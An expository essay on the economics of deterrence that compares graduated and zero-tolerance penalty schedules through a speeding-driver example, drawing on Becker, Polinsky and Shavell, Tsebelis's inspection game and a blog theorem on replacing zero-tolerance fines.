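# Graduated and zero-tolerance penalties for deterring rational agents

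## What a penalty has to do to deter a rational agent

Deterrence is the use of a threatened penalty to keep people from doing something they would otherwise gain from. Economists model the person as an agent who weighs the gain from a violation against the likely loss, and they work out which penalties are enough to make the agent comply. Most of their examples are crimes, tax evasion and pollution, but the reasoning applies to any rule that limits an activity and any agent that gains by exceeding the limit.

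On a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour, the authority that sets the fines can charge one large amount for any excess, so that driving at 56 costs as much as driving at 90. Or it can charge an amount that starts from zero at 55 and grows with every mile per hour above it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of a 1968 article that gave the subject its modern form, describes a cartoon about a fine that grows in this way. A police car carries a sign that announces a limit of 30, a five-dollar fine for every mile over it, and the advice to pick a speed one can afford. The cartoon illustrates a fair objection to such fines. A tiny fine for a tiny excess seems to invite drivers to speed a little, and one might naturally suspect that only a jump at the limit itself can hold a driver in a hurry to 55.

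### The deterrence condition

An agent maximises utility if it values each option by its outcome, weighting uncertain outcomes by their probability, and takes the option with the highest value. Becker says that this approach does not assume people have perfect knowledge or calculate very fast, and that offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but different benefits and costs.

The legal limit is the highest level of the activity that carries no penalty. If the police never fine anyone below 60, the legal limit is 60, whatever speed is posted. On the road in the example, they fine everyone above 55, so the legal limit is 55. Violation size, x, is how far the agent goes past the legal limit, so a driver at 60 has x = 5 and a driver at the limit has x = 0.

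The private gain g(x) is what the agent gains, before any penalty, from a violation of size x instead of stopping at the limit. The penalty schedule assigns a penalty p(x) to each violation size. Both must be measured in the same unit, such as dollars. Becker converts punishments other than fines into money, counting a prison term as the earnings the offender loses plus the value he places on his lost freedom.

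For the driver, let

g(x) = 10x − x²/4.

The first mile per hour over the limit is worth almost 10 dollars to him in time saved. Each additional one is worth less because his fuel costs and risk of a crash rise. His total gain peaks at 100 dollars when x = 20 (75 miles per hour), and by x = 40 he is no better off than at the limit.

Suppose first that every violation leads to a fine. A driver who chooses x ends up with g(x) − p(x), and a driver who stays at the limit ends up with zero. He stays there if

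p(x) > g(x) for every x above zero.

A penalty equal to the gain leaves the agent indifferent. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) assumes for simplicity that an indifferent person does not offend, but it is safer not to rely on that.

A flat fine of 101 dollars meets the condition. The most a driver can gain from a violation is 100 dollars, so any violation leaves him at least a dollar worse off than obeying. A flat fine of 90 dollars does not meet it. It makes speeding unprofitable at excesses below about 13.7 miles per hour and above about 26.3, but speeding in between is still profitable. The driver chooses x = 20, pays 90 dollars and keeps 10. He would choose the same speed with no fine, because subtracting the same amount from the gain of every violation does not change which violation is best. A penalty that covers the gain at most violation sizes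 may therefore have no effect on behaviour.

In practice the driver may get away with it. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability that he has to pay it. Call that probability q(x), since it may depend on how fast he drives. The deterrence condition becomes

q(x) · p(x) > g(x) for every x above zero.

If cameras catch one speeding driver in ten, the fine of 101 dollars has an expected value of only 10.10, and the driver goes back to 75. A flat fine would now have to exceed 1,000 dollars. (Becker saw that an enforcer could exploit this trade-off and save money with high fines and rare checks.)

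Multiplying the fine by its probability measures its deterrent effect exactly only for a risk-neutral agent, who is indifferent between a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 dollars and a certain loss of 100. The driver in the example is risk neutral. A smaller expected penalty would keep a risk-averse driver at the limit, while a risk-seeking driver would need a larger one.

### Kinds of penalty schedule

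A zero-tolerance penalty is at least some fixed positive amount for any violation, however small, and may rise with x. A flat penalty is the special case in which every violation carries the same penalty, so p(x) = F for all x above zero.

A graduated penalty is zero at the limit and rises continuously with the violation size x. The agent can therefore make the penalty as small as it likes by making x small enough. The fine in the cartoon is graduated, with p(x) = 5x, if the police charge for fractions of a mile.

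A stepped penalty has several jumps, like speeding fines that set one amount for each band of excess speed. If the first jump is at the limit, the penalty is also a zero-tolerance one.

The table shows what the driver does under one or two schedules of each kind, with certain detection.

| Schedule | Penalty in dollars | Driver's choice | Fine paid | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | x = 20 | 0 | 100 |
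| Flat | 90 | x = 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Flat | 101 | stays at the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-tolerance, rising | 60 + 3x | stays at the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Graduated | 5x | x = 10 | 50 | 25 |
| Stepped | 40 up to x = 10, 80 up to x = 20, 120 beyond | x = 10 | 40 | 35 |

The rising zero-tolerance penalty starts at only 60 dollars, well below the driver's maximum gain, but it still deters him because it stays above g(x) at every x. The gap is smallest at x = 14, where the penalty is 102 dollars and the gain is 91.

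The cartoon's fine halves the driver's excess speed without bringing him back to the limit. The stepped fine has the same effect, because he drives at the top of the cheapest band, where one more mile per hour would cost him 40 dollars. A steeper graduated fine would slow him further, and a flat fine can also fail, as the 90-dollar one does, so neither result shows that graduated fines are ineffective in general.

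The penalty schedule a driver faces can also differ from the one on paper. A flat fine can work like a rising one if a patrol is more likely to stop a car going 90 than one going 60, because the expected penalty then rises with speed even though the fine does not.

### What else a sanction can vary with

Lawyers speak of graduated sanctions in several senses, and most of them have nothing to do with violation size. Raskolnikov, in *Six Degrees of Graduation*, a 2016 essay on legal sanctions that takes most of its examples from US tax law, separates six dimensions along which a sanction can vary:

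- Aggressiveness is how far the conduct departs from what the law permits. In a 55 zone, driving at 90 is more aggressive than driving at 60.
- Magnitude is the size of the stake. A penalty set as a percentage of unpaid tax grows with the sum unpaid.
- Culpability is the offender's state of mind, for instance whether he acted knowingly or with intent.
- Effort to comply is the care he took to find out what the law required, which may include paying for expert advice.
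- Likelihood of detection matters where the penalty depends on whether the offender hid the act. For transactions that lack economic substance, the tax penalty is 20% if the taxpayer disclosed them and 40% if not.
- Offence history is the record of earlier violations. A penalty that rises with their number is an escalating penalty.

Violation size corresponds to aggressiveness on this list, not to magnitude. Someone who plainly evades a ten-dollar tax bill is very aggressive, even though the sum is trifling, and a cautious view of an unclear rule may save a taxpayer a million dollars. The difference hardly shows in the speeding example, because a single number, x, fixes both how far the driver departs from the rule and how much he gains. Where the same departure can bring different gains, a schedule that depends on x alone has to cover the largest gain that anyone could get from a violation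 of that size.

Real penalties often mix the dimensions. Raskolnikov finds five of the six in a single US penalty for understating tax. He reports that economists understand magnitude well. The basic argument is that a taxpayer who underpays by more gains more, so a sanction equal to the tax saved removes the incentive. He considers aggressiveness the most important dimension to a legal analyst, but also one of the three with the least developed theory, along with culpability and offence history. His main complaint is that economic models of tax seldom let taxpayers choose how aggressive to be. The driver in the example does choose, but he knows exactly where the legal line is.

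"Zero tolerance" has a looser meaning in schools and policing. The OHRC, Ontario's human rights commission, notes that the phrase has no universally accepted definition. In one common usage, authorities punish major and minor misbehaviour equally severely, which is close to a flat penalty. School policies under this name usually also impose a set punishment regardless of circumstances such as intent, provocation or a clean record. The definition above requires only that the penalty jump at the limit, so an authority could impose a zero-tolerance penalty and still excuse a driver who was rushing someone to hospital. The jump can also be small, such as a five-dollar fine for any excess.

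### From Beccaria to Becker

Beccaria stated the deterrence condition in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), long before anyone wrote it as algebra. He held that a punishment works if the evil it brings exceeds the good the offender expects from the crime, and he included the certainty of punishment in that calculation. He called any severity beyond this "superfluous, and therefore tyrannical".

Jeremy Bentham turned the thought into a list of rules in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). His first rule is that the value of the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. Otherwise, he warned, the offence will be committed anyway and the whole punishment will be wasted, as with the 90-dollar fine. Later rules add that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain and more remote in time. On this view, a ticket that arrives by post two months later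 would have to be larger than one handed over at the roadside. Bentham anticipated the objection that passion does not calculate. He replied that everyone calculates, some less exactly than others, and that the desire for money is the passion most given to calculation.

After Bentham, as Polinsky and Shavell tell it, economists left the subject almost untouched until Becker's article of 1968. Becker wrote the offender's choice as a problem of expected utility. Let Y be the offender's income including what the offence brings, f the fine, q the probability of conviction, and U the utility he gets from a given income. The offence is then worth

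q · U(Y − f) + (1 − q) · U(Y)

to him, and he commits it if this exceeds what he could get from his time and resources elsewhere. For a risk-neutral offender, U is a straight line and the expression reduces to Y − qf, which is the expected penalty again.

Beccaria thought that certainty prevents crime better than severity does, and Becker found the same opinion common among people with judicial experience. In Becker's model, this is true only for offenders who like risk. Raising q by some percentage deters them more than raising f by the same percentage. The two changes deter a risk-neutral driver equally, so doubling the number of fines has the same effect as doubling their size.

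Becker's larger departure was to ask how many offences a society should permit. If deterrence were the only aim, he wrote, a state could raise the probability of conviction close to one, set punishments above the offender's gain, and reduce the number of offences almost at will. He thought this the wrong aim because catching and punishing people is costly and some offences do more good than harm.

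### Complete and optimal deterrence

A penalty can aim for complete deterrence, where nobody crosses the limit, or optimal deterrence, where the only people who cross it are those whose gain exceeds the harm they do. Hylton (2018), in *Whom Should We Punish, and How?*, traces the first aim to Beccaria and Bentham, who wanted to take the profit out of crime, and the second to Becker, who wanted offenders to bear the costs they impose on others. In Hylton's example, a railway that has to pay for its accidents will cut some services and keep those that earn more than the harm they cause.

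Polinsky and Shavell give the standard derivation of the best fine. People differ in what they would gain from an act that does harm h, and those whose gain exceeds the fine go ahead. Social welfare is the sum of their gains minus the harm they cause. The fine doesn't affect this sum directly because it only transfers money. Welfare is highest when people act if and only if their gain exceeds h, so the best fine is h if detection is certain and h/q if offenders pay only with probability q.

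Suppose that driving 20 over the limit causes $60 of expected harm to other people. If the fine for driving that fast is also $60, a driver who gains $100 from it will speed and pay the fine, while one who gains $40 will not. Both drivers have made the right choice by the standard of optimal deterrence, but the fine has failed by the standard of complete deterrence because the first driver still speeds.

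When harm grows with speed, the optimal fine grows too. Suppose the harm is 4 dollars for each mile per hour over the limit, and the fine equals the harm. The driver in the example then chooses x = 12, where one more mile per hour is worth the 4 dollars it costs him. His gain is 84 dollars and the harm is 48, so the surplus is 36, which is larger than at any other speed, including the legal limit. A fine of this kind is a price. Becker answered the complaint that fines immorally put offences up for sale by saying that six months in jail is also a price for stealing a car, measured in time.

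The two aims coincide when the harm always exceeds the gain, because a fine equal to the harm then deters everyone. They also move closer together if society refuses to count the offender's gain as a benefit, a position that Polinsky and Shavell report without adopting. The best policy then involves more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. Complete deterrence of rule-breaking can also be optimal if the law exempts everyone whose gain is at least as great as the harm, as it might exempt an ambulance. A fine far above the harm then deters only people who should be deterred. This requires the enforcer to know each person's gain as well as the harm.

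Without such exemptions, the two aims require different knowledge. For optimal deterrence, the enforcer needs a good estimate of the harm, because too high a fine keeps some people at the limit who should have exceeded it. For complete deterrence, the enforcer needs only an upper bound on the gain and can err on the high side. The driver goes the same 55 miles per hour whether the fine is 101 or 10,000 dollars, and he never pays it as long as the police make no mistakes. Keeping an agent within a limit requires complete deterrence, so the relevant quantities are the largest possible g(x) and the largest penalty the enforcer can impose.

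## Whether some penalty can always keep an agent within the limit

Let G be the agent's largest possible gain from any violation, which is 100 dollars for the driver. If G is finite, detection is certain and the enforcer can set any fine, then some penalty always keeps the agent within the limit. A flat fine F larger than G is enough, because every violation then brings in at most G and costs F. Becker's remark that a state could cut offences almost at will follows from the same reasoning.

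The proof also works with weaker premises. If the probability that a violator pays is at least q for any violation, a flat fine above G/q is enough. G does not have to be finite either. If every extra mile per hour were worth 10 dollars to a driver, however fast he went, no flat fine would deter him, but a fine of 10x + 1 dollars for driving x miles per hour over the limit would, because it exceeds his gain at every speed.

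When penalties have a ceiling, even a finite gain may be too large to deter. Let M be the largest penalty the enforcer can impose, and suppose for now that the size of the penalty doesn't affect the chance of detection. If any schedule deters the agent, a flat penalty of M does too, because it is at least as large at every violation size x. The enforcer can therefore keep the agent within the limit if the expected value of M exceeds his gain at every x. If it is less than his gain at even one x, no zero-tolerance or graduated schedule will keep him within the limit.

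### High fines and rare checks

The driver's flat fine has to exceed 1,000 dollars when cameras catch one speeder in ten, 10,000 when they catch one in a hundred, and 100,000 when they catch one in a thousand. These combinations deter him equally well, but the ones with higher fines cost the state less, because cameras, patrols and courts are expensive and raising the fine costs almost nothing.

Becker concluded that, with risk-neutral offenders, the state should lower the probability of conviction almost to zero and raise the fine until the expected fine brings offences to the level it wants. The argument is even stronger for risk-averse offenders, because a rare large fine deters them more than a frequent small one with the same expected value. It fails for risk-seeking offenders, whom certainty deters more than severity. Convicting fewer offenders saves taxpayers money on police, and Becker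 thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries used harsh punishments to make up for catching so few offenders.

Becker did not formally consider an upper limit on fines. Polinsky and Shavell explain in their survey that later economists, including themselves, noticed that with such a limit his argument makes the largest possible fine the best one for every offence. Many found this unrealistic and looked for reasons to set lower fines, such as risk aversion. Heavily fining only a few offenders exposes them all to a large risk, which a society that counts their welfare should weigh against such fines. But this objection applies only if some people go on offending. Polinsky and Shavell find that where the law penalises only those who fall below a standard, and everyone meets it, nobody bears the risk and the largest fine is again the best.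 Risk aversion is therefore a weak objection to high fines meant for complete deterrence, as long as the enforcer makes no mistakes.

The assumption that raising a fine doesn't change the chance of paying it is more doubtful. Becker suggested that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. Suppose cameras catch one speeding driver in ten, and courts uphold every fine of 1,100 dollars but only one in twenty fines of 11,000 dollars. The expected fine for speeding is then 110 dollars under the smaller penalty, which keeps the driver at the speed limit, but only 55 dollars under the larger one, which doesn't stop him from speeding.

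### Offenders who cannot pay

Nobody can pay more than he owns. If the driver's entire wealth is 800 dollars, his expected fine is at most 800 dollars times the probability of detection, so it can exceed his gain of 100 dollars only if that probability is above 12.5%. If the probability is 10%, his expected loss can't exceed 80 dollars, however large the fine. In general, fines alone deter an agent with wealth w only if the probability of detection exceeds G/w. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a person who has too little to pay a penalty.

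Polinsky and Shavell's model of the optimal fine limits the fine to the offender's wealth, w. If w is less than h/q, the harm divided by the probability of punishment, the best available fine takes everything he has and still deters too little. In *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, Polinsky and Shavell (1990) let the fine rise with the harm and find that it levels off at the offender's wealth. Every act above a certain level of harm then carries the same expected fine, qw, so fines deter the most harmful acts too little and give an offender no reason to choose the less harmful of two such acts.

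The ceiling is less strict when the gain is money that the enforcer can seize. A thief who owns 800 dollars and steals 100 has 900 to lose. If the state takes all of it when it catches him, the theft has an expected cost of 900q, which exceeds 100 when q is above 11.1%. If detection were certain, taking back the stolen money plus one dollar would deter even a thief who owned almost nothing. The driver's gain is mostly time, which no court can take back. In their survey, Polinsky and Shavell also assume that gains in general cannot be taken back, though they acknowledge that this would often not fit the facts.

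Adding prison raises the maximum penalty above what the offender can pay in fines. At a detection rate of 5%, the driver has to face a penalty worth more than 2,000 dollars to him. The court could take his 800 dollars and add a prison term that he would pay more than 1,200 dollars to avoid. Polinsky and Shavell show that a state should use fines up to the offender's full wealth before it adds any prison, because fines cost society less. They also note that the threat of prison costs nothing if everyone complies, since nobody serves the sentence. The maximum penalty is still limited, however, because the longest prison sentence is life.

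An enforcer with a small budget may do better to concentrate its checks. Polinsky and Shavell credit this idea to Lando and Shavell, who considered a tax office that audits only people whose surnames begin with certain letters. Suppose the police have the budget to catch 10% of speeding drivers, each of whom owns 800 dollars. If they spread the checks evenly, the expected fine is at most 80 dollars, which deters nobody. If they instead check only half the roads and announce which half, detection there rises to 20% and the expected fine to 160 dollars. As long as drivers can't switch routes, those on the checked roads stay at the limit and the rest speed, so the same budget deters half the drivers but still can't deter all of them.

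### Paying to avoid detection

Offenders can also spend money or effort on hiding. In an extension of their 1990 model, Polinsky and Shavell let the probability of detection fall as the fine rises, assuming that people try harder to escape a larger fine. A higher fine may then raise or lower the expected fine. If raising the fine from 500 to 1,000 dollars led drivers to hide so well that the probability of detection fell from 10% to 4%, the expected fine would fall from 50 dollars to 40.

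The higher fine would not necessarily make speeding more attractive, because the offender also has to pay for hiding. Suppose the driver gains 100 dollars by speeding and can rent a device for 30 dollars a trip that cuts his chance of paying a fine from 10% to 1%. Without the device, a fine of 1,100 dollars would keep him at the limit, since his expected loss of 110 dollars exceeds his gain. With it, he expects to lose 30 dollars in rent and 11 in fines, so he speeds and expects to come out 59 dollars ahead. The police have to raise the fine above 7,000 dollars to stop him.

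Raising the fine never helps an agent who must spend money to avoid detection. Any precaution he takes against the larger fine was also available against the smaller one, and would have left him with a lower expected loss. His total spending on hiding and expected fines therefore cannot fall as the fine rises. A larger fine can help him if it makes a jury reluctant to convict, because the jury's leniency costs him nothing. A large enough fine still deters him if he cannot be sure of escaping even by spending his whole gain, G. The existence result fails if he can buy complete safety from detection for less than G. If G is 100 dollars, a 30-dollar device that made him impossible to catch would leave him 70 dollars ahead whatever the fine.

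### Leaving the regulated activity

A driver can also avoid fines by not driving. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, show that when people can quit the activity, a larger penalty can reduce the number who comply. Their result depends on the enforcer sometimes penalizing law-abiding people by mistake, because otherwise those people would have no reason to care how large the penalty is.

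In their example, a regulator checks everyone, but one check in four goes wrong and either clears a violator or penalises someone who complied. The effort of complying varies from person to person and is spread evenly between 0 and 1, on the same scale as the penalty. With a penalty of 1, a person who complies loses his effort plus an expected ¼ in mistaken penalties, while a violator expects to lose ¾. People comply if their effort is less than ½, so half of them do. Doubling the penalty raises these expected penalties to ½ and 1½, and everyone complies, which so far matches the standard result.

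Now suppose that people can stay out of the activity. Of 100 people, 20 would get a benefit of 1½ from taking part and 80 would get ½. With a penalty of 1, all of the high-benefit people take part, and half of them comply. Low-benefit people would lose by taking part and violating, so they take part only if they can comply at a cost below ¼. Twenty of them do so and the other 60 stay away. When the penalty doubles, all 20 high-benefit people comply, but all 80 low-benefit people stay away because mistaken penalties now use up their whole benefit. The number of people who comply falls from 30 to 20. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov calculate that it falls whenever more than two thirds of the population have the low benefit.

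The number of violators has also fallen, from 10 to zero, so the larger penalty achieves complete deterrence and the existence result stands. But 20 people who were obeying the rule have also given up the activity, and a still larger penalty would drive out more. At a penalty of 6 in the same example, the expected loss from mistakes would be 1½, and nobody would take part. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov give the example of drivers who may take public transport or stay at home because they fear a mistaken fine.

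### Infinite penalties

The enforcer would not have to estimate G or q if the penalty were infinitely bad. Any chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain, so an agent who could obey without risking the penalty would always obey. A theorist can write such a penalty into a utility function, although no court can impose one.

The calculation fails when lawful choices carry some risk of crossing the limit by accident. Suppose a driver who aims for 55 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drifting over the limit on a downhill stretch. At 50 the chance is one in ten thousand. If he plans to stay at home it is one in a million, because he may still have to rush someone to hospital. Multiplying any of these chances by an infinite loss gives an infinitely bad expected utility, the same as driving at 90 on purpose. Since all his options have the same expected utility, the infinite penalty gives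 him no reason to obey.

One repair is to rank the options by their chance of a violation and consider everything else only to break exact ties. This correctly ranks deliberate speeding last, but the driver will now give up anything for the slightest reduction in risk. He stays at home, and he would also sell his car and leave his job if that cut the chance from one in a million to one in two million. The benefits of driving, which are the reason for having a speed limit instead of a ban on cars, no longer affect his choice.

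Very large finite penalties have a milder form of the same effect. Suppose detection is certain. With a fine of 10,000 dollars, the driver's expected fine for drifting over the limit is 10 dollars at 55 and 1 dollar at 50, so he slows from 55 to 50 only if the lost time is worth less than 9 dollars to him. With a fine of 10 million dollars, his expected fine is 1,000 dollars at 50 and 10 dollars at home, so he cancels any trip worth less than 990 dollars. Uncertainty about where the limit lies makes agents cautious in a similar way. An enforcer who wants people to keep using the road should therefore set the fine above G/q but not enormously above it, which again requires estimating both G and q.

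### Enforcers who respond to compliance

So far the probability of detection has been something the enforcer sets, or something the driver can lower at a cost. But police officers have other uses for their time, and if nobody speeds they have little reason to stand beside the road. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that Becker and his followers had overlooked this. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because his decision does not affect the weather, but the chance of meeting the police depends on how many people speed. Tsebelis called treating a thinking opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed himself alone on his island until he found a footprint.

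He modelled the situation as what economists now call an inspection game. Suppose the driver gains 100 dollars by going 75 miles per hour instead of keeping to the limit. He chooses his speed at the same time as the police decide whether to check his car. A check costs them 20 dollars, and catching a speeder is worth 100 dollars to them. If the fine is more than 100 dollars, no pair of fixed choices is stable. The driver obeys if the police always check, but if he always obeys, they stop checking. He then speeds, so they start checking again.

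The game has a stable outcome only if both sides act unpredictably, each with a probability that leaves the other side indifferent. (Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium.) The driver is indifferent when the expected fine equals his gain. With a fine F, the inspection rate must therefore be

G/F.

The police are indifferent when the expected reward from a check equals its cost. If a check costs k and catching a speeder is worth r, the share of drivers who speed must be

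k/r.

With the numbers above, this share is 20/100, or 20%. If more than 20% of drivers speed, checks bring in more money than they cost, so the police make more of them. If fewer speed, checks lose money and the police cut back.

| Fine in dollars | Inspection rate | Drivers who speed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 20% |

The formula for speeding does not include the fine. Doubling the fine from 1,000 to 2,000 dollars halves the number of inspections but does not change the number of violations. Tsebelis proved this for any game in which the public prefers to obey the law when the police enforce it and to violate it when they don't, while the police prefer to enforce the law only when people break it. He accepted that a higher penalty probably reduces violations in the short run, but once the police notice, they enforce the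 law less and violations rise again. Rewards for obeying the law also reduce enforcement without reducing violations.

If Tsebelis is right, no finite fine would stop all speeding on this road. When the fine F rises, the police inspect correspondingly less often, so the expected fine never exceeds the driver's gain. Changing the police's incentives would work better. If a cheaper camera cut the cost of a check from $20 to $5, for example, the share of drivers who speed would fall to 5%.

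### Who moves first

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, replied that Tsebelis's result fails when the policy-maker moves first. If the police announce that they will check 11% of cars, and drivers know they will do it, a $1,000 fine gives speeding an expected cost of $110 and everyone obeys. With a $2,000 fine, checking 5.5% of cars is enough. This restores Becker's trade-off, in which a higher fine lets the police check fewer cars without encouraging anyone to speed.

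Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found that even when both sides move at once, the result holds only if the policy-maker chooses among separate options rather than from a continuous range, and only for small enough changes in the payoffs. For example, if the fine falls from $1,000 to $90, the driver gains by speeding even when the police check every car, and the share of drivers who speed jumps from 20% to 100%. Raising the fine from $90 to $200 would therefore greatly reduce speeding, but further increases would not reduce it further unless the police could commit themselves.

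Other critics doubted that the game resembled real policing. William Bianco objected that the police and the public meet repeatedly rather than once, and Peter Ordeshook argued that a two-player game is too simple. Tsebelis stood by his analysis (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990).

The reply from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen is the most damaging of these, but it depends on the police carrying out the checks they promise. Once everyone obeys, each check costs 20 dollars and catches nobody, so the police would save money by not checking. Fixed cameras make the commitment easier, because the money is already spent. An authority that pays officers to patrol can find it hard to tell whether they do. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that sees only how many offenders its monitors catch. The number may be low because the monitors are idle, or because they are so diligent that hardly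 anyone offends. If two levels of effort would produce the same number of catches, the authority can secure only the lower one. A higher expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring that the authority can secure.

### The inspection game in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the game on 196 people, half of them potential thieves and half inspectors. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe the design. The participants first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, the computer randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check one of them and received 10 points for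 uncovering a theft. The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One group started with the low fine and the other with the high one.

The formulas predict a theft rate of 5/10, or 50%, under both fines. The inspection rate should fall from 5/6, or 83%, under the low fine to 5/25, or 20%, under the high one. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the 15 rounds.

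| Fine | Group | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Low fine first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 6 | High fine first | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| 25 | Low fine first | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25 | High fine first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Inspectors did check less under the high fine, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. Theft also fell, which his theorem rules out. The small drop in checking can explain the fall in theft. Under the low fine, inspectors checked about half the time, so a thief could expect to lose about 3 points and gain 5. Under the high fine, they still checked often enough that he could expect to lose at least 7 points for the same gain.

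Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limits on human reasoning. They simulated the experiment with players who learned from experience, then added random noise to the players' decisions. Average theft and inspection rates came close to the predictions without noise, but the simulation resembled the human data when about half of each decision was left to chance. They concluded that punishment deters people because people are not fully rational. The fall in theft is well supported, since it appeared whichever fine came first. The explanation is less certain because, as they acknowledge, their results depend on the kind of noise they chose.

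Slow learning may also explain part of the gap. Participants faced each fine for only 15 rounds, and Rauhut found that people learn slowly in such situations, so theft under the high fine might have risen back towards 50% in a longer experiment. On either explanation, a higher fine would deter fully rational agents less than it deterred these participants, unless the inspectors could commit in advance to a rate of checks.

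## The theorem that a graduated penalty can replace a zero-tolerance one

A flat penalty at the highest level available deters an agent whenever any other schedule does. Less obviously, a theorem from 2008 shows that if a zero-tolerance fine keeps a driver at 55 miles per hour, a fine that starts from zero at 55 and is no larger than the zero-tolerance fine at any speed can nearly always keep him there too.

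The theorem comes from Bannalia, the personal blog of Joaquín M López Muñoz, not from the economic literature on law enforcement. López Muñoz is a telecommunications engineer, according to the author's note to his programming article *Advancing the State of the Art for std::unordered_map Implementations* (2022), which first appeared on the blog.

### The model and the theorem

In the model from Bannalia's *Zero tolerance and behavior control* (11 March 2008), a person chooses how far to go in some activity, such as driving fast or evading tax. His utility before any legal penalty combines the attractions of going further, such as money or pleasure, with the drawbacks, such as fear of an accident or moral concerns. The post assumes that this utility rises to a single peak and then falls. People whose peak is at or below the legal limit obey without any penalty, so a penalty is needed only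 for those whose peak lies beyond it, such as the driver, whose utility peaks at 75.

The post calls a penalty "progressive" if it is continuous and never falls as the violation grows. This is a graduated penalty, except that it may stay level over some range. The post claims that for any zero-tolerance penalty that works, there is an equally effective progressive penalty that is no larger for any violation. López Muñoz gave this as his main reason for doubting the benefits of zero tolerance, which he thinks punishes small offences more than necessary.

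Bannalia's *Theorem on zero tolerance and behavior control* (2008) followed on 31 March with a proof, which needs a slightly stronger condition than the original claim. Every violation must leave the agent worse off than stopping at the limit by at least some fixed positive amount ε, however small. The original claim required only that every violation leave him worse off.

In terms of the private gain g(x), the theorem starts from a zero-tolerance penalty p(x) that never falls as x grows. Suppose that g(x) is continuous with a single peak beyond the limit, and that

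p(x) ≥ g(x) + ε for every x above zero.

Then there is a graduated penalty s(x) such that

g(x) < s(x) ≤ p(x) for every x above zero.

The left-hand inequality means that the new penalty deters the agent, and the right-hand one that it is nowhere larger than the old penalty.

A flat fine of 101 dollars meets the condition with ε = 1, because the driver's gain never exceeds 100 dollars. The rising fine of 60 + 3x dollars meets it with ε = 11, because it exceeds his gain by at least 11 dollars. Any flat fine F above the largest gain G meets the condition with ε = F − G.

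### The proof

The idea is to make the penalty follow the agent's gain and stay slightly above it. Let x* be the violation size at which the gain peaks, so x* = 20 for the driver. Choose a margin d(x) that is zero at the limit, rises continuously, and never exceeds ε. The post suggests a straight line,

d(x) = εx/x*.

Up to the peak, set the new penalty to the gain plus this margin:

s(x) = g(x) + d(x).

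Beyond the peak, keep it constant at s(x*), which is at most G + ε.

This penalty is zero at the limit, continuous, and increasing up to the peak, because the gain and the margin both are. It exceeds the agent's gain by d(x) at every violation up to the peak, so it deters him from all of them. Beyond the peak, his gain falls while the penalty stays the same, so going further only makes him worse off.

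The last step of the proof is to show that s never exceeds p. Up to the peak, p(x) is at least g(x) + ε, and s(x) is at most g(x) + ε because the margin never exceeds ε. Beyond the peak, p(x) is at least p(x*), which is at least s(x*).

The construction depends on the old penalty only through ε, so a single graduated fine can replace every zero-tolerance fine that leaves the driver at least a dollar worse off for any violation, whether that fine is 101 dollars, 60 + 3x dollars or a million dollars.

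### A graduated fine for the driver

For the driver, g(x) = 10x − x²/4. With ε = 1 and the straight-line margin, which is x/20, the new fine is

s(x) = 10.05x − x²/4 up to x = 20, and 101 dollars beyond.

| Speed | Gain in dollars | Flat fine | Graduated fine | Net loss, flat | Net loss, graduated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 9.75 | 101 | 9.80 | 91.25 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 43.75 | 101 | 44.00 | 57.25 | 0.25 |
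| 65 | 75.00 | 101 | 75.50 | 26.00 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 93.75 | 101 | 94.50 | 7.25 | 0.75 |
| 75 | 100.00 | 101 | 101.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 85 | 75.00 | 101 | 101.00 | 26.00 | 26.00 |

The driver stays at 55 under both fines, so a fine doesn't have to jump at the limit to keep him there, at least in this model. The cartoon's fine of five dollars per mile failed because it was smaller than his gain at every speed less than 20 over the limit, not because it started from zero.

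The graduated fine is much smaller for small violations, but at 75 it too must exceed 100 dollars, so it doesn't help an enforcer who cannot charge that much.

The last two columns show that the lower fines deter by a smaller margin. Speeding by one mile per hour costs the driver 91 dollars more than it is worth to him under the flat fine, but only five cents more under the graduated fine. A smaller ε would reduce that margin further. No graduated fine can keep a fixed minimum margin over the gain, because the fine and the gain both start from zero at the speed limit.

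### Why the margin must not shrink to zero

Without a fixed ε, the theorem fails. Suppose the driver faces this zero-tolerance fine:

p(x) = (g(x) + 100)/2 for x between 0 and 20, and 101 dollars from x = 20.

The fine jumps to 50 dollars at the limit and then climbs towards 100. Below x = 20 it exceeds his gain by

p(x) − g(x) = (20 − x)²/8,

which is 12.50 dollars at 65 miles per hour, 12.5 cents at 74 and about an eighth of a cent at 74.9. At 75 the fine jumps to 101 dollars and the margin is a dollar again. Every violation costs the driver more than it brings in, so he stays at the limit.

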